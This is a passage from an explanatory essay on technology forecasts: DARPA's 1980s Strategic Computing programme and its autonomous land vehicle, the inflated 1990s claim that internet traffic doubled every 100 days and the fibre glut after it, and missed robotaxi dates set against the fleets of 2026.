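All three also relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA wanted these to grow to 30,000 rules and run up to five times faster than the events they modelled, so a commander could try out a plan before acting on it.

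DARPA's schedule for the land vehicle depended on its schedule for expert systems. DARPA wanted the vehicle to cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. To navigate, it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

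The plan also set dates for the vehicle's vision software, which was to recognise crude objects in simple terrain by 1986, match landmarks to a map by 1988, handle both landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain by 1990, and carry out reconnaissance by 1992. DARPA estimated that this would require 1 trillion operations a second, when affordable machines managed fewer than 100 million. The plan therefore set dates for parallel computers too. They were to reach 1 billion operations a second by 1986 for processing signals such as camera images, and 1 trillion by about the end of the decade. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into no more than 15 cubic feet, about the size of a small refrigerator, and use less than a kilowatt of power.

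These numbers look more exact than they were. Elsewhere in the same document, DARPA put the vehicle's requirement at 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, ten to a hundred times less. The estimates rested partly on a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it drove along corridors. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same calculations would have to run 15,000 times faster. Open country is also much harder to interpret than a corridor, and DARPA could only guess how much harder. Nor would a faster computer correct a program that mistook a shadow for a ditch.

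DARPA's planners left themselves some flexibility by writing that the timelines were not a closed "PERT" chart, which project managers use to work out which tasks must finish before others can start. But the three projects began at about the same time as the research they depended on. A July 1983 draft had conceded that success would require "technological breakthroughs", and Roland and Shiman point out that the projects' managers had to design systems around inventions that nobody could describe or date.

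### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. Universities and other companies would develop better vision software under separate contracts, and Martin would install it. Those contracts took longer to arrange, so the vision research started after work on the vehicle had begun. Carnegie Mellon University received its contract in January 1985, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in August, and three other contractors well into 1986.

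DARPA then widened the gap by adding a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one on the original schedule. Martin had no time for experimental parts, so it bought most of what it needed off the shelf. The vehicle was an eight-wheeled fibreglass box, three metres high, with a video camera on top. Its software looked for the edges of the road, calculated the centre line and steered along it.

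The first test was to follow about a kilometre of road, and the rules let the vehicle drive without using its vision system for up to a quarter of the distance. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than most people walk, and used vision to steer for 870 of those metres. DARPA claimed that this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. In November 1985 the vehicle passed a harder test, which had a sharp bend, required a higher speed and did not allow driving without vision. Two years later it reached 20 km/h on the road and averaged 14 km/h in a test that required 10 km/h. It also steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h.

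The vehicle was less reliable than the project's successful demonstrations implied. Its behaviour changed from day to day with the light, and dirt on the tarmac, tree shadows and patches from road repairs also caused errors. The University of Maryland's first road-following program worked in the laboratory, but on the real road it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. Maryland replaced it with one that assumed the ground was perfectly flat. A third program could handle hills but not bends, and a fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

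Martin's engineers always had a demonstration a few months away, so they worked on whatever it required. One subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but could not even be tested in a car park. In the two months before one demonstration, the team ran more than 400 tests. Outside researchers were supposed to use the vehicle to test their own ideas, but Martin could rarely spare it, and its computers did not run the operating system the universities used. The emphasis on speed also led Martin to neglect research that was best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide an image into separate objects.

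Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had expected this problem and paid Carnegie Mellon to build its own test vehicle. The university converted a Chevrolet van, Navlab, which carried its computers and graduate students and at first moved at ten centimetres a second. Carnegie Mellon had no public demonstrations to prepare for. From 1986, some of its software was transferred to Martin's vehicle. In the summer of 1987, Martin's vehicle drove across open country for the first time, choosing its own route from a digital map and steering around bushes, gullies and rocks with software from the Hughes company.

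In November 1987, the day after the successful test with the dustbins, a panel of officials and researchers visited Martin's site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He argued that much of their effort went into finding existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, at $3 million to $4 million a year, but few accepted. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle and showed little interest in this one, and DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

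The Pilot's Associate, one of the other two projects, never reached a cockpit. The Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund research, reports that in March 1988 the program took 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute simulated flight. Its developers had expected about that speed at that stage and were counting on faster computers. But the program also could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up after them.

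DARPA's battle management project succeeded. Its contractors installed a test system next to the operations room of the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and fed it the same data the staff received. Naval officers tried it and told the developers what to change. By 1987 it could do planning work in 90 minutes that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy routinely used it to track which ships were ready for duty.

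### The cuts, and what a billion dollars bought

The budget fell well short of the plan. At the end of 1985 Congress passed a law that imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit, and DARPA's research offices suffered badly. From 1985 to 1988 Strategic Computing received about $407 million, on the figures that Roland and Shiman give. The plan's $600 million, less the $50 million meant for 1984, implied $550 million for those years. (Part of the shortfall was only a transfer, since DARPA's work on a new chip material moved to the missile defence programme.)

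These cuts certainly delayed the parallel computers, whose 1986 budget dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million within months, and several demonstration projects never received the machines they were expecting. Some insiders believe the cuts explain why the programme did not achieve more, but the failures in AI are hard to blame on lost funding. The programme's budget for AI research fell only 8%, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and rose to $22.9 million the following year.

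A second round of cuts targeted AI itself. Schwartz took over the computing office in late 1987 and visited the researchers to see what they had achieved. DARPA usually picked a goal and pushed towards it despite the obstacles, but Schwartz preferred to wait for a promising opportunity. He saw none in AI, because programs that worked on small problems failed on large ones and nobody had a new idea for fixing this. He said that however many galley slaves you use and however hard you beat them, "you are not going to row to the moon." DARPA's combined spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz spared the areas he thought were progressing, and gave more money to speech recognition and Navlab.

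He chose to back parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who managed that part of the programme, had never tied it closely to the three military projects. He gave small sums to many designs and larger sums to those that kept working as they grew. One of them, the Connection Machine, had 65,536 simple processors in its second version, and by 1988 it could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems. Squires's programme helped persuade a sceptical industry that computers with very large numbers of processors had a future, though they remained difficult to program.

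DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, on top of its ordinary computing research. The programme did not achieve machine intelligence. As that original aim faded, its managers regrouped the successful parts under the name "high performance computing" and adopted a new goal of solving "grand challenges", large scientific problems that needed very fast computers. They kept the pyramid diagram from the original plan. According to Roland and Shiman, only the accountants noticed when the programme ended in June 1993.

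This renaming makes the programme difficult to evaluate. It failed at the main purpose set out in the 1983 plan but did rather well against the goals its managers had adopted by 1991. The original plan is the fairer standard for judging the timeline, because Congress agreed to fund that plan, but the parallel computers still count as a benefit in judging whether the money was well spent.

### Was the planning wrong, or the methods?

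One explanation for the failure is the schedule. Roland and Shiman conclude that the land vehicle held back the technology it was meant to advance, and used up money that might have done more good in the laboratories. The evidence for this is strong in the vehicle's case. Martin's engineers avoided new methods because a public failure would have been embarrassing, and they rehearsed one course 400 times, which taught them less than varied experiments might have.

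Schwartz's explanation was that the methods could not do the job on any schedule. If he was right, researchers without Martin's deadlines should have had the same trouble, and they largely did. Carnegie Mellon worked on Navlab at its own pace, and in 1991 its researchers still held that no single vision system could cope with every kind of road, let alone open country. DARPA also paid two companies to build expert systems that others could adapt to any task. The companies had no vehicle to demonstrate, but their products never became usable for the military projects.

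Japan's ICOT organised its work quite differently from DARPA, with one institute, one programming method and no military vehicle to demonstrate, but it too ended up with fast parallel computers and little practical AI. Both programmes were based on the belief that intelligence was largely a matter of applying enough explicit rules fast enough. Two cases cannot settle the question, but they fit Schwartz's account better than the idea that DARPA's deadlines were to blame.

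Speech recognition is also useful evidence, because the same people set similar dates for it as for vision. The plan called for a system that could recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary by fiscal year 1988. Carnegie Mellon had one by 1987, with 95% accuracy. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA never had to lower its eventual goal of 10,000 words. Much of this work relied on statistical models of how sounds follow one another, which researchers had been developing since the 1970s and which improved as computers got faster. So a dated plan did no obvious harm where a workable method already existed.

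On balance, the evidence suggests that poor methods kept DARPA from reaching machine intelligence and that poor planning made the failure more expensive. But the two problems were partly linked. The planners set targets in rules per second, which built one theory of intelligence into the schedule and left no obvious place for a group with a different theory. Strategic Computing gave little weight to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following human-written rules. Carnegie Mellon used them in Navlab's successor, which drove at up to 62 miles an hour on the motorway.

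### Why a shared date worked for chips and not here

The chip roadmaps of the 1990s gave suppliers a reason to trust that their partners would invest too. DARPA's contractors did not need that assurance, because DARPA was paying them. A university vision group still got its money if Martin Marietta never used its software, and many of the researchers cared little whether it did. The groups wrote in different programming languages for different machines, and their programs seldom worked together. DARPA's AI manager, Robert Simpson, considered continuing to fund groups only if they delivered usable software, which would have given them a stake in one another's success, but he decided against it.

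DARPA lacked a way to make a computer see, and confidence could not produce one. Suppose the vehicle needed four things by 1992: vision, route planning, a fast computer and a version of that computer small enough to carry. If each had an 80% chance of being ready, the chance of having all four would be about 41%. If vision had only a 10% chance, the figure would fall to about 5%. Even if perfect coordination made the other three certain to be ready, it would rise only to 10%.

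Chipmakers had also shrunk their circuits many times before they wrote a roadmap. The next generation was another step of the same kind, even if some of the materials for it did not exist yet, and they could measure the result in nanometres. Vision researchers had no similar record from which to estimate their next step, and "complex terrain" could mean almost anything. Speech researchers were closer to the chipmakers, since they could count the words in a vocabulary and the errors in a transcript.

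Finally, chipmakers had customers waiting who could buy from rivals if the chips were late. The Navy wanted its planning system enough to give the developers a room, live data and its officers' time, and this project was the one that worked. The Army had no interest in the land vehicle. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

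## The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies told investors that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. They planned their networks around this growth rate, though hardly any of them had checked it. DARPA's planners, by contrast, argued over their dates before publishing them.

The figure came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNET ran the largest internet backbone, the long-distance lines that carry data between cities. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, traces the figure's first formal appearance to a 1997 Inktomi white paper that quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* included the figure twice, once as fact and once as UUNET's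 estimate. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said". Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in reports from both the department and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry.

Rival carriers also used the claim. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand. In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko cites this as one of many such statements that came with no data.

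### What the measurements showed

Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the main American backbone and measured its traffic, which had doubled every year since 1990. Private carriers then took over, and most did not publish their figures. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), both at AT&T's research laboratories, therefore had to estimate traffic indirectly in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*.

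They made several estimates of monthly internet traffic at the end of 1997. About 1,200 terabytes a month passed through the public exchange points where carriers hand data to one another. (A terabyte is a trillion bytes.) They guessed that this was 30% of all traffic, which implied a total of 4,000 terabytes. One large carrier, MCI, reported about 740 terabytes a month and had 20% to 30% of the market, which implied a total between 2,500 and 3,700. As a check, they multiplied 20 million home accounts by 25 hours a month online and a typical download speed, and got about 1,000 terabytes. They expected office users to at least double that. These rough estimates agree to within a factor of two.

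The table compares the later estimates in *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) with what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days after 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
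| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

The claim had been close to true for about two years. Between December 1994 and December 1996, traffic grew about 92-fold, doubling every 112 days, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. Growth then fell back to between 70% and 150% a year, or roughly a doubling. Inktomi's data ended in 1996, so the figure was already more than a year out of date when the Commerce Department repeated it.

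Doubling every 100 days means 3.65 doublings a year, which multiplies traffic by about 12.6. Over three years, traffic grows nearly 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles yearly. A company that builds for the faster rate when traffic only doubles yearly has about 250 times the capacity it needs after three years.

Anyone could have spotted the problem by 2000. Traffic of 37 million terabytes a month, divided among America's 150 million internet users, would have been about 750,000 bits a second per user, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

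### Traffic or capacity?

O'Dell may have been describing capacity rather than traffic. In a talk at Stanford, *The future of the Internet*, O'Dell (2000) said that the capacity of UUNET's network doubled "every four months or so", which would be eightfold growth in a year. He measured capacity by multiplying the speed of each line by its length, and on that measure the network grew about sevenfold between mid-1998 and mid-1999. He accepted that traffic was doubling only once a year in an email that November, which Soo (2000) forwarded to a mailing list for network engineers in *pretty cool paper re "myth of Internet growth numbers"*. He argued that capacity had to grow faster than traffic because any computer might suddenly request data from any other, so the network needed spare capacity on every route.

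Capacity can grow faster than traffic for a while, as a network reaches new cities, but not for long. If traffic doubled each year while capacity grew 8-fold each year, then in three years traffic would grow 8-fold and capacity 512-fold, leaving 64 times as much capacity for each bit carried. Either the average bit would have to travel 64 times as far, or the lines would be nearly empty.

People who were there still disagree about whether UUNET misled anyone deliberately. WorldCom told Dreazen that the number had always referred to capacity. Yu (2010) remembered it, in a discussion on the engineers' mailing list, as an honest statistic about UUNET's own traffic over a limited period. Neither explanation accounts for what UUNET's chief operating officer told the Washington Post in September 2000, which was that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

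The confusion mattered because companies build capacity in response to forecasts, and the industry's own spending had begun to look like evidence of demand. The surge of 1995 and 1996 had left a real shortage of equipment and lines, and carriers spent 1997 and 1998 catching up. In a 2010 *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, Odlyzko suggests that this construction made the traffic claim more believable.

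O'Dell told the Stanford audience that UUNET had to prepare for at least another millionfold growth in five years. He joked that it was the sales department's job to make sure anybody needed it.

### The fibre and the crash

By June 2001, companies had spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of fibre around the world in two years, according to the Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. In September 2002, Dreazen reported that American carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre they had installed. The price of capacity had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, so a connection that once cost $1,000 would have cost about $120. Most of the long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts. The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing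 in July 2002 that nearly 500,000 Americans in the telecommunications industry had lost their jobs, that its shares had lost about $2 trillion in value in two years, and that it owed almost $1 trillion (*Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, printed 2006).

The 2.7% figure exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber that goes in it, so a sensible carrier lays many spare strands and connects lasers to them only when it needs them. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001), a trade magazine article, reported a finding by the consultancy TeleChoice that more than 63% of routes between major American cities were at or near capacity. TeleChoice argued that unlit strands should not count. The collapse in prices is better evidence of a glut than the 2.7% figure, because it would be hard to explain if most routes had been short of capacity.

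### Did the number cause the glut?

Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* compares supply and demand from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. The length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised each strand's capacity about a hundredfold. Together, these changes potentially increased total capacity 500-fold.

Total demand for long-distance capacity grew about fourfold over four years, while internet traffic grew 16-fold, because the internet used only about 10% of that capacity in 1997. Business data lines used 45% and grew 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and grew 10% a year. Over four years, total demand therefore grew by a factor of 0.10 × 16 + 0.45 × 3.8 + 0.45 × 1.5, or about 4.

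The added fibre alone would have roughly matched demand, but better equipment raised capacity far above it. A carrier that knew demand would grow fourfold and that each strand could carry a hundred times as much would have bought new lasers and done very little digging. The 100-day claim hid this, because if internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold in four years, and even 500 times the capacity would have been too little.

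So many companies were able to build for reasons other than the claim. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the industry to new entrants, and investors were eager to fund businesses connected with the internet. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to changes in technology and regulation, which also made demand very hard to forecast. In *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002), analysts blamed new carriers that pursued growth at any cost.

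According to Powell's testimony, the shares of long-distance companies fell 68% in the first seven months of 2002, and those of wireless companies fell 71%. The comparison is rough, but wireless companies had not overbuilt long-distance fibre, so something broader than the 100-day claim was pulling the sector down. The obvious candidate is cheap capital and its sudden withdrawal.

AT&T blamed WorldCom, arguing that its false traffic figures had caused the glut, Converge Digest reported. AT&T was hardly neutral, and it had also spread the story. Until the end of 2000, its own internet division told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year. Odlyzko then met the division's managers and persuaded them to stop. They had not heard of the research that he and Coffman had done at AT&T.

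Deregulation and easy money would probably have produced a boom even without the claim, but the claim seems to have made it larger and steered more of the investment into long-distance fibre.

### Why companies that doubted it could still build

Most engineers at the large carriers knew the claim was wrong. Those who answered Odlyzko's request for memories in 2010 said that by the late 1990s they already disbelieved UUNET's numbers, which did not fit the traffic they exchanged with it. They kept quiet in public for several reasons. Managers at one carrier, Genuity, feared that if they admitted to slower growth, people would conclude that Genuity was losing customers. Some engineers did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. The number was also useful, because expansion plans got less scrutiny when people believed the internet was growing so fast. At AT&T, staff seemed disappointed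 to learn that traffic was growing more slowly, even though it meant that their share of the market was doubling.

Companies that doubted the forecast had another reason to build if they could borrow the money. Suppose a network costs $1 billion to build, and the company borrows $800 million of it. The network will be worth $10 billion if traffic explodes and $300 million if it doesn't, and the directors privately put the chance of an explosion at 3%. On average the network is worth $591 million, much less than it costs. But the shareholders put in only $200 million. If traffic explodes, they keep $9.2 billion after repaying the loan (ignoring interest), and a 3% chance of that is worth $276 million. If it doesn't, the lenders bear most of the loss. In a case like this, directors can benefit shareholders by building even if they don't believe the forecast, as long as lenders believe it enough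 to make the loan.

Even an accurate forecast could have led to a glut, because each carrier planned for the same growth without allowing for the others. Today's data centre projections carry the same risk. Powell described companies borrowing staggering amounts to build "nearly identical networks". A consultant told Gerena that in Washington, D.C., each company was laying fibre next to what another had laid the month before, until the mayor suspended the digging. However, there was less duplication than the route maps implied. In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, Hogendorn (2011) separated the lines that carriers owned from those they had swapped or leased from one another, and concluded that only the swapping and leasing was excessive.

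The chip suppliers gained from a common date because each needed the others' products. Long-distance carriers all sold the same product, so each new network made the others worth less. They needed faster local connections to homes, but few of them built any. Gerald Faulhaber of the Wharton business school told Knowledge at Wharton that everyone was entering the long-haul business and nobody was building the distribution networks. In 2002, only about 14 million of the 65 million American households that paid for internet access had broadband.

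Some people in the industry thought overbuilding was impossible because capacity would create its own demand. In 1998 Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic, which always fills up. If that were right, the traffic forecast would have been self-fulfilling. Coffman and Odlyzko found that when Britain's academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third. On a similar Swiss link, traffic grew at a steady 88% a year for almost five years, with only a brief spurt after the network tripled its capacity. Crowe's forecast of a fibre shortage was partly self-defeating, since companies that expected a shortage built enough fibre to prevent one.

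### Who paid and who gained

Defenders of the boom reply that the fibre outlasted it. In 2001 a New York Times editorial, which the Slashdot contributor securitas summarised in *Putting The Fiber Glut In Historical Perspective*, compared the fibre to the railways and the interstate highways. Carriers later put many of the unused strands into service as traffic grew, and internet companies could rent long-distance capacity for much less than its builders had expected to charge.

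The credit the boom deserves for this depends on how soon the fibre was needed. By the end of 2001 potential capacity had grown about 125 times as much as demand. Demand would take seven years to catch up if it doubled every year, and more than 14 if it grew 40% a year, the rate the WorldCom executive Vint Cerf thought possible for internet traffic in 2003. Carriers could have laid much of the same fibre later, with less debt, so the main benefit of the boom was that the fibre arrived early and sold cheaply.

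The cost was also smaller than the $2 trillion that shareholders lost. Most of that loss reversed earlier gains on paper, and people who had sold in time kept theirs. A better measure is the money spent on unneeded construction. The consultant Mark Bruneau estimated that the industry overspent by $70 billion or more between 1997 and 2002, as reported in Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*. There was also lasting damage, since investment fell by half and, according to Noam (2006), research dwindled.

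Shareholders who bought late, lenders and laid-off workers bore most of the losses. Users got cheap bandwidth, and the bankers and analysts who had helped raise the money kept their fees. Level 3's shares lost more than 95% of their value, but the company survived. In 2002 it raised $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and began buying its weaker rivals.

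## Promised dates for driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2019, several carmakers and technology companies announced dates for driverless cars and missed nearly all of them. Driverless taxis (robotaxis) arrived roughly five years late, and by then most of the companies that had promised them had given up.

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2 a person must watch the road all the time, and at level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the car alerts them. A level 4 car drives unsupervised under certain conditions, for example inside one city, and a level 5 car, which does not exist yet, would do so everywhere.

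### What the companies promised

| Who and when | Promise | Level meant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle", working as a commercial taxi in 2021 | 4 | Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | At least 4 | Almost no driverless rides by 2021 |
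| Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" | 5 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | A robotaxi service "at scale" in dense cities in 2019 | 4 | GM's subsidiary Cruise postponed it in July 2019 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, joining the fleet from 2020 | 4 | About 4,000 cars of all makes in October 2026 |
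| Tesla, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Close to 5 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

Ford's 2021 date for a fully autonomous car was a target. The press release, which Electrek (2016) reprinted, announces an "intent", but the headline of Durbin's (2016) Associated Press story, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, omits that qualification. Ford did specify that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would work as a taxi before ordinary buyers could have one. BMW and Volvo had also chosen 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

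In *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer forecast that driverless fleets would provide most of Lyft's rides across the country within five years. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) lists the planned stages: fixed routes in 2017, flexible routes below 25 miles an hour in 2018, then everything else. Zimmer also expected private car ownership to "all but end" in major American cities by 2025.

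Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast "complete autonomy in approximately two years" in December 2015, so his later prediction of a million robotaxis was at least his third with a date. GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors that the company's driverless cars would be ready in 2019 if they kept improving at their current rate.

### Why the dates looked reasonable

Outsiders could partly check the rate Ammann had in mind. California makes companies that test self-driving cars on its roads report how often the safety driver has to take over. The table shows the figures for Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, next to what they would have been if the improvement from 2015 to 2016 had continued.

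| Year | Miles between takeovers | At the 2015–16 rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 21,000 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 87,000 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 360,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 | 1.5 million |

The average American driver crashes about once every 500,000 miles, according to a federal estimate that Fortune (2026) cites. The extrapolated line reaches that distance in early 2020, in the middle of the promised dates. This extrapolation would have seemed reasonable in 2016.

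Rare situations explain much of why progress slowed. Suppose a car has ten common faults that each cause a takeover every 1,000 miles, and 10,000 rare ones that each cause one every 10 million miles. The common faults together cause a takeover every 100 miles, and the rare ones together cause one every 1,000. Engineers fix the ten common faults in the first year, and the distance between takeovers rises elevenfold, from 91 miles to 1,000. In the second year the test fleet drives a million miles and runs into about 950 of the rare faults. The engineers fix every one, which takes far more work than the first year's fixes, but the distance rises by only about 10%, to 1,100 miles.

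A fleet that drove 50 million miles would meet nearly all 10,000 faults. Waymo drove that far without a driver between April and June 2026, as Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports, but no company had a test fleet anywhere near that size in 2017. (Real roads also have faults much rarer than one in 10 million miles, so the list never quite ends.)

The takeover rate was also a doubtful measure of readiness. Companies had some discretion over which takeovers to report, and could improve their rate by driving on easier streets. And a car can be ready for passengers while still needing a lot of help. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulator's figures showing that Waymo's remote staff assist its cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo can still run a service because a car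 that needs help usually has time to stop and wait for it. A safety driver taking over at speed is dealing with a more urgent problem, but a count of takeovers doesn't separate the dangerous ones from the merely awkward.

Test driving could not have shown by 2020 that driverless cars were safe enough. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers did. Waymo's total reached 271 million miles only in June 2026.

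### The money

Two well-known totals for investment in driverless cars differ fivefold because they count different things. Kerry and Karsten of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found about $80 billion of deals between August 2014 and June 2017. Their total includes deals involving chipmakers and ride-hailing apps, as well as company takeovers, where the money went to the previous shareholders rather than to research. The Information, a technology news site, estimated that 30 companies had spent $16 billion on developing the technology by the end of 2019, more than half of it by Waymo, Cruise and Uber. This is closer to what the work cost, but it is partly guesswork because Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not publish Waymo's accounts.

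Some of the spending was clearly tied to a date. When Ford named 2021, it also said it would triple its investment in semi-autonomous systems and more than double its research team in Palo Alto (Sage and Lienert, 2016, *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021*). Ford put $75 million into Velodyne, which makes lidar sensors that measure distance with laser pulses. GM had already invested $500 million in Lyft. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was more careful when it promised Cruise $2.25 billion in 2018, holding back $1.35 billion until the cars were ready for commercial service.

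### Argo and Cruise

Ford's main investment in driverless cars was Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up to which it committed $1 billion in 2017. Volkswagen later contributed cash and a business, together worth $2.6 billion. In May 2022 Argo started running cars in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel. That October its owners shut it down, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". Ford shifted its work to driver assistance at levels 2 and 3, although in 2016 it had planned to skip level 3.

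Cruise got further, and was selling driverless rides in San Francisco by the summer of 2022. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited the time and money that expansion would take, and growing competition.

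Much of that competition came from Waymo. Fourteen months later, Waymo (2026) announced that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week up to late October) |
| Cars | About 4,000 (October) | 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas register (late November), plus Model Ys |
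| Total distance | 271 million miles with no human driver (to June) | 10 million "autonomous" miles (December) |

Waymo was serving 15 American cities by the end of October, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. It completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, repeats Bloomberg's city-by-city fleet estimates, which put nearly 60% of the cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo would give around 600,000 rides a week nationally. The actual number is probably lower because several of the other cities are new.

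Waymo still publishes dates, and the recent ones are more accurate. In 2025 it planned to have 3,500 cars in 2026 (CBT News, *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*), and it has passed that number. Its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Technology Magazine, *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*) looks out of reach on the estimate above. It now hopes to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, a number it once expected to reach around 2022 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

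Tesla's figures need more care. Its Austin service appeared to drop safety monitors across the fleet only in August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) found that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without pedals or a steering wheel. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the 10 million miles may include supervised driving.

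The other large operators are Chinese. Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each had about 1,000 robotaxis around the start of 2026. Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) describes Pony.ai and WeRide as serious competitors abroad. Baidu's ride count does not measure crashes per mile.

The evidence on safety is good for Waymo and thin for Tesla. Waymo compares its record with human drivers on similar streets and finds 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. It had three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's study of itself deserves some suspicion, but *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, found an 81% reduction in injury crashes. It relied on Waymo's own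 mileage figures and covered a fifth of the distance. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%, ranging from 76% in Phoenix to none in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, which human drivers also use.

Fortune counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles of Tesla's Austin service up to early 2026 and called this eight times the human rate. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies must report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. IIHS judged that only 22% of the crashes driverless companies reported were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would count, compared with 1.6 for human drivers over the same distance. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

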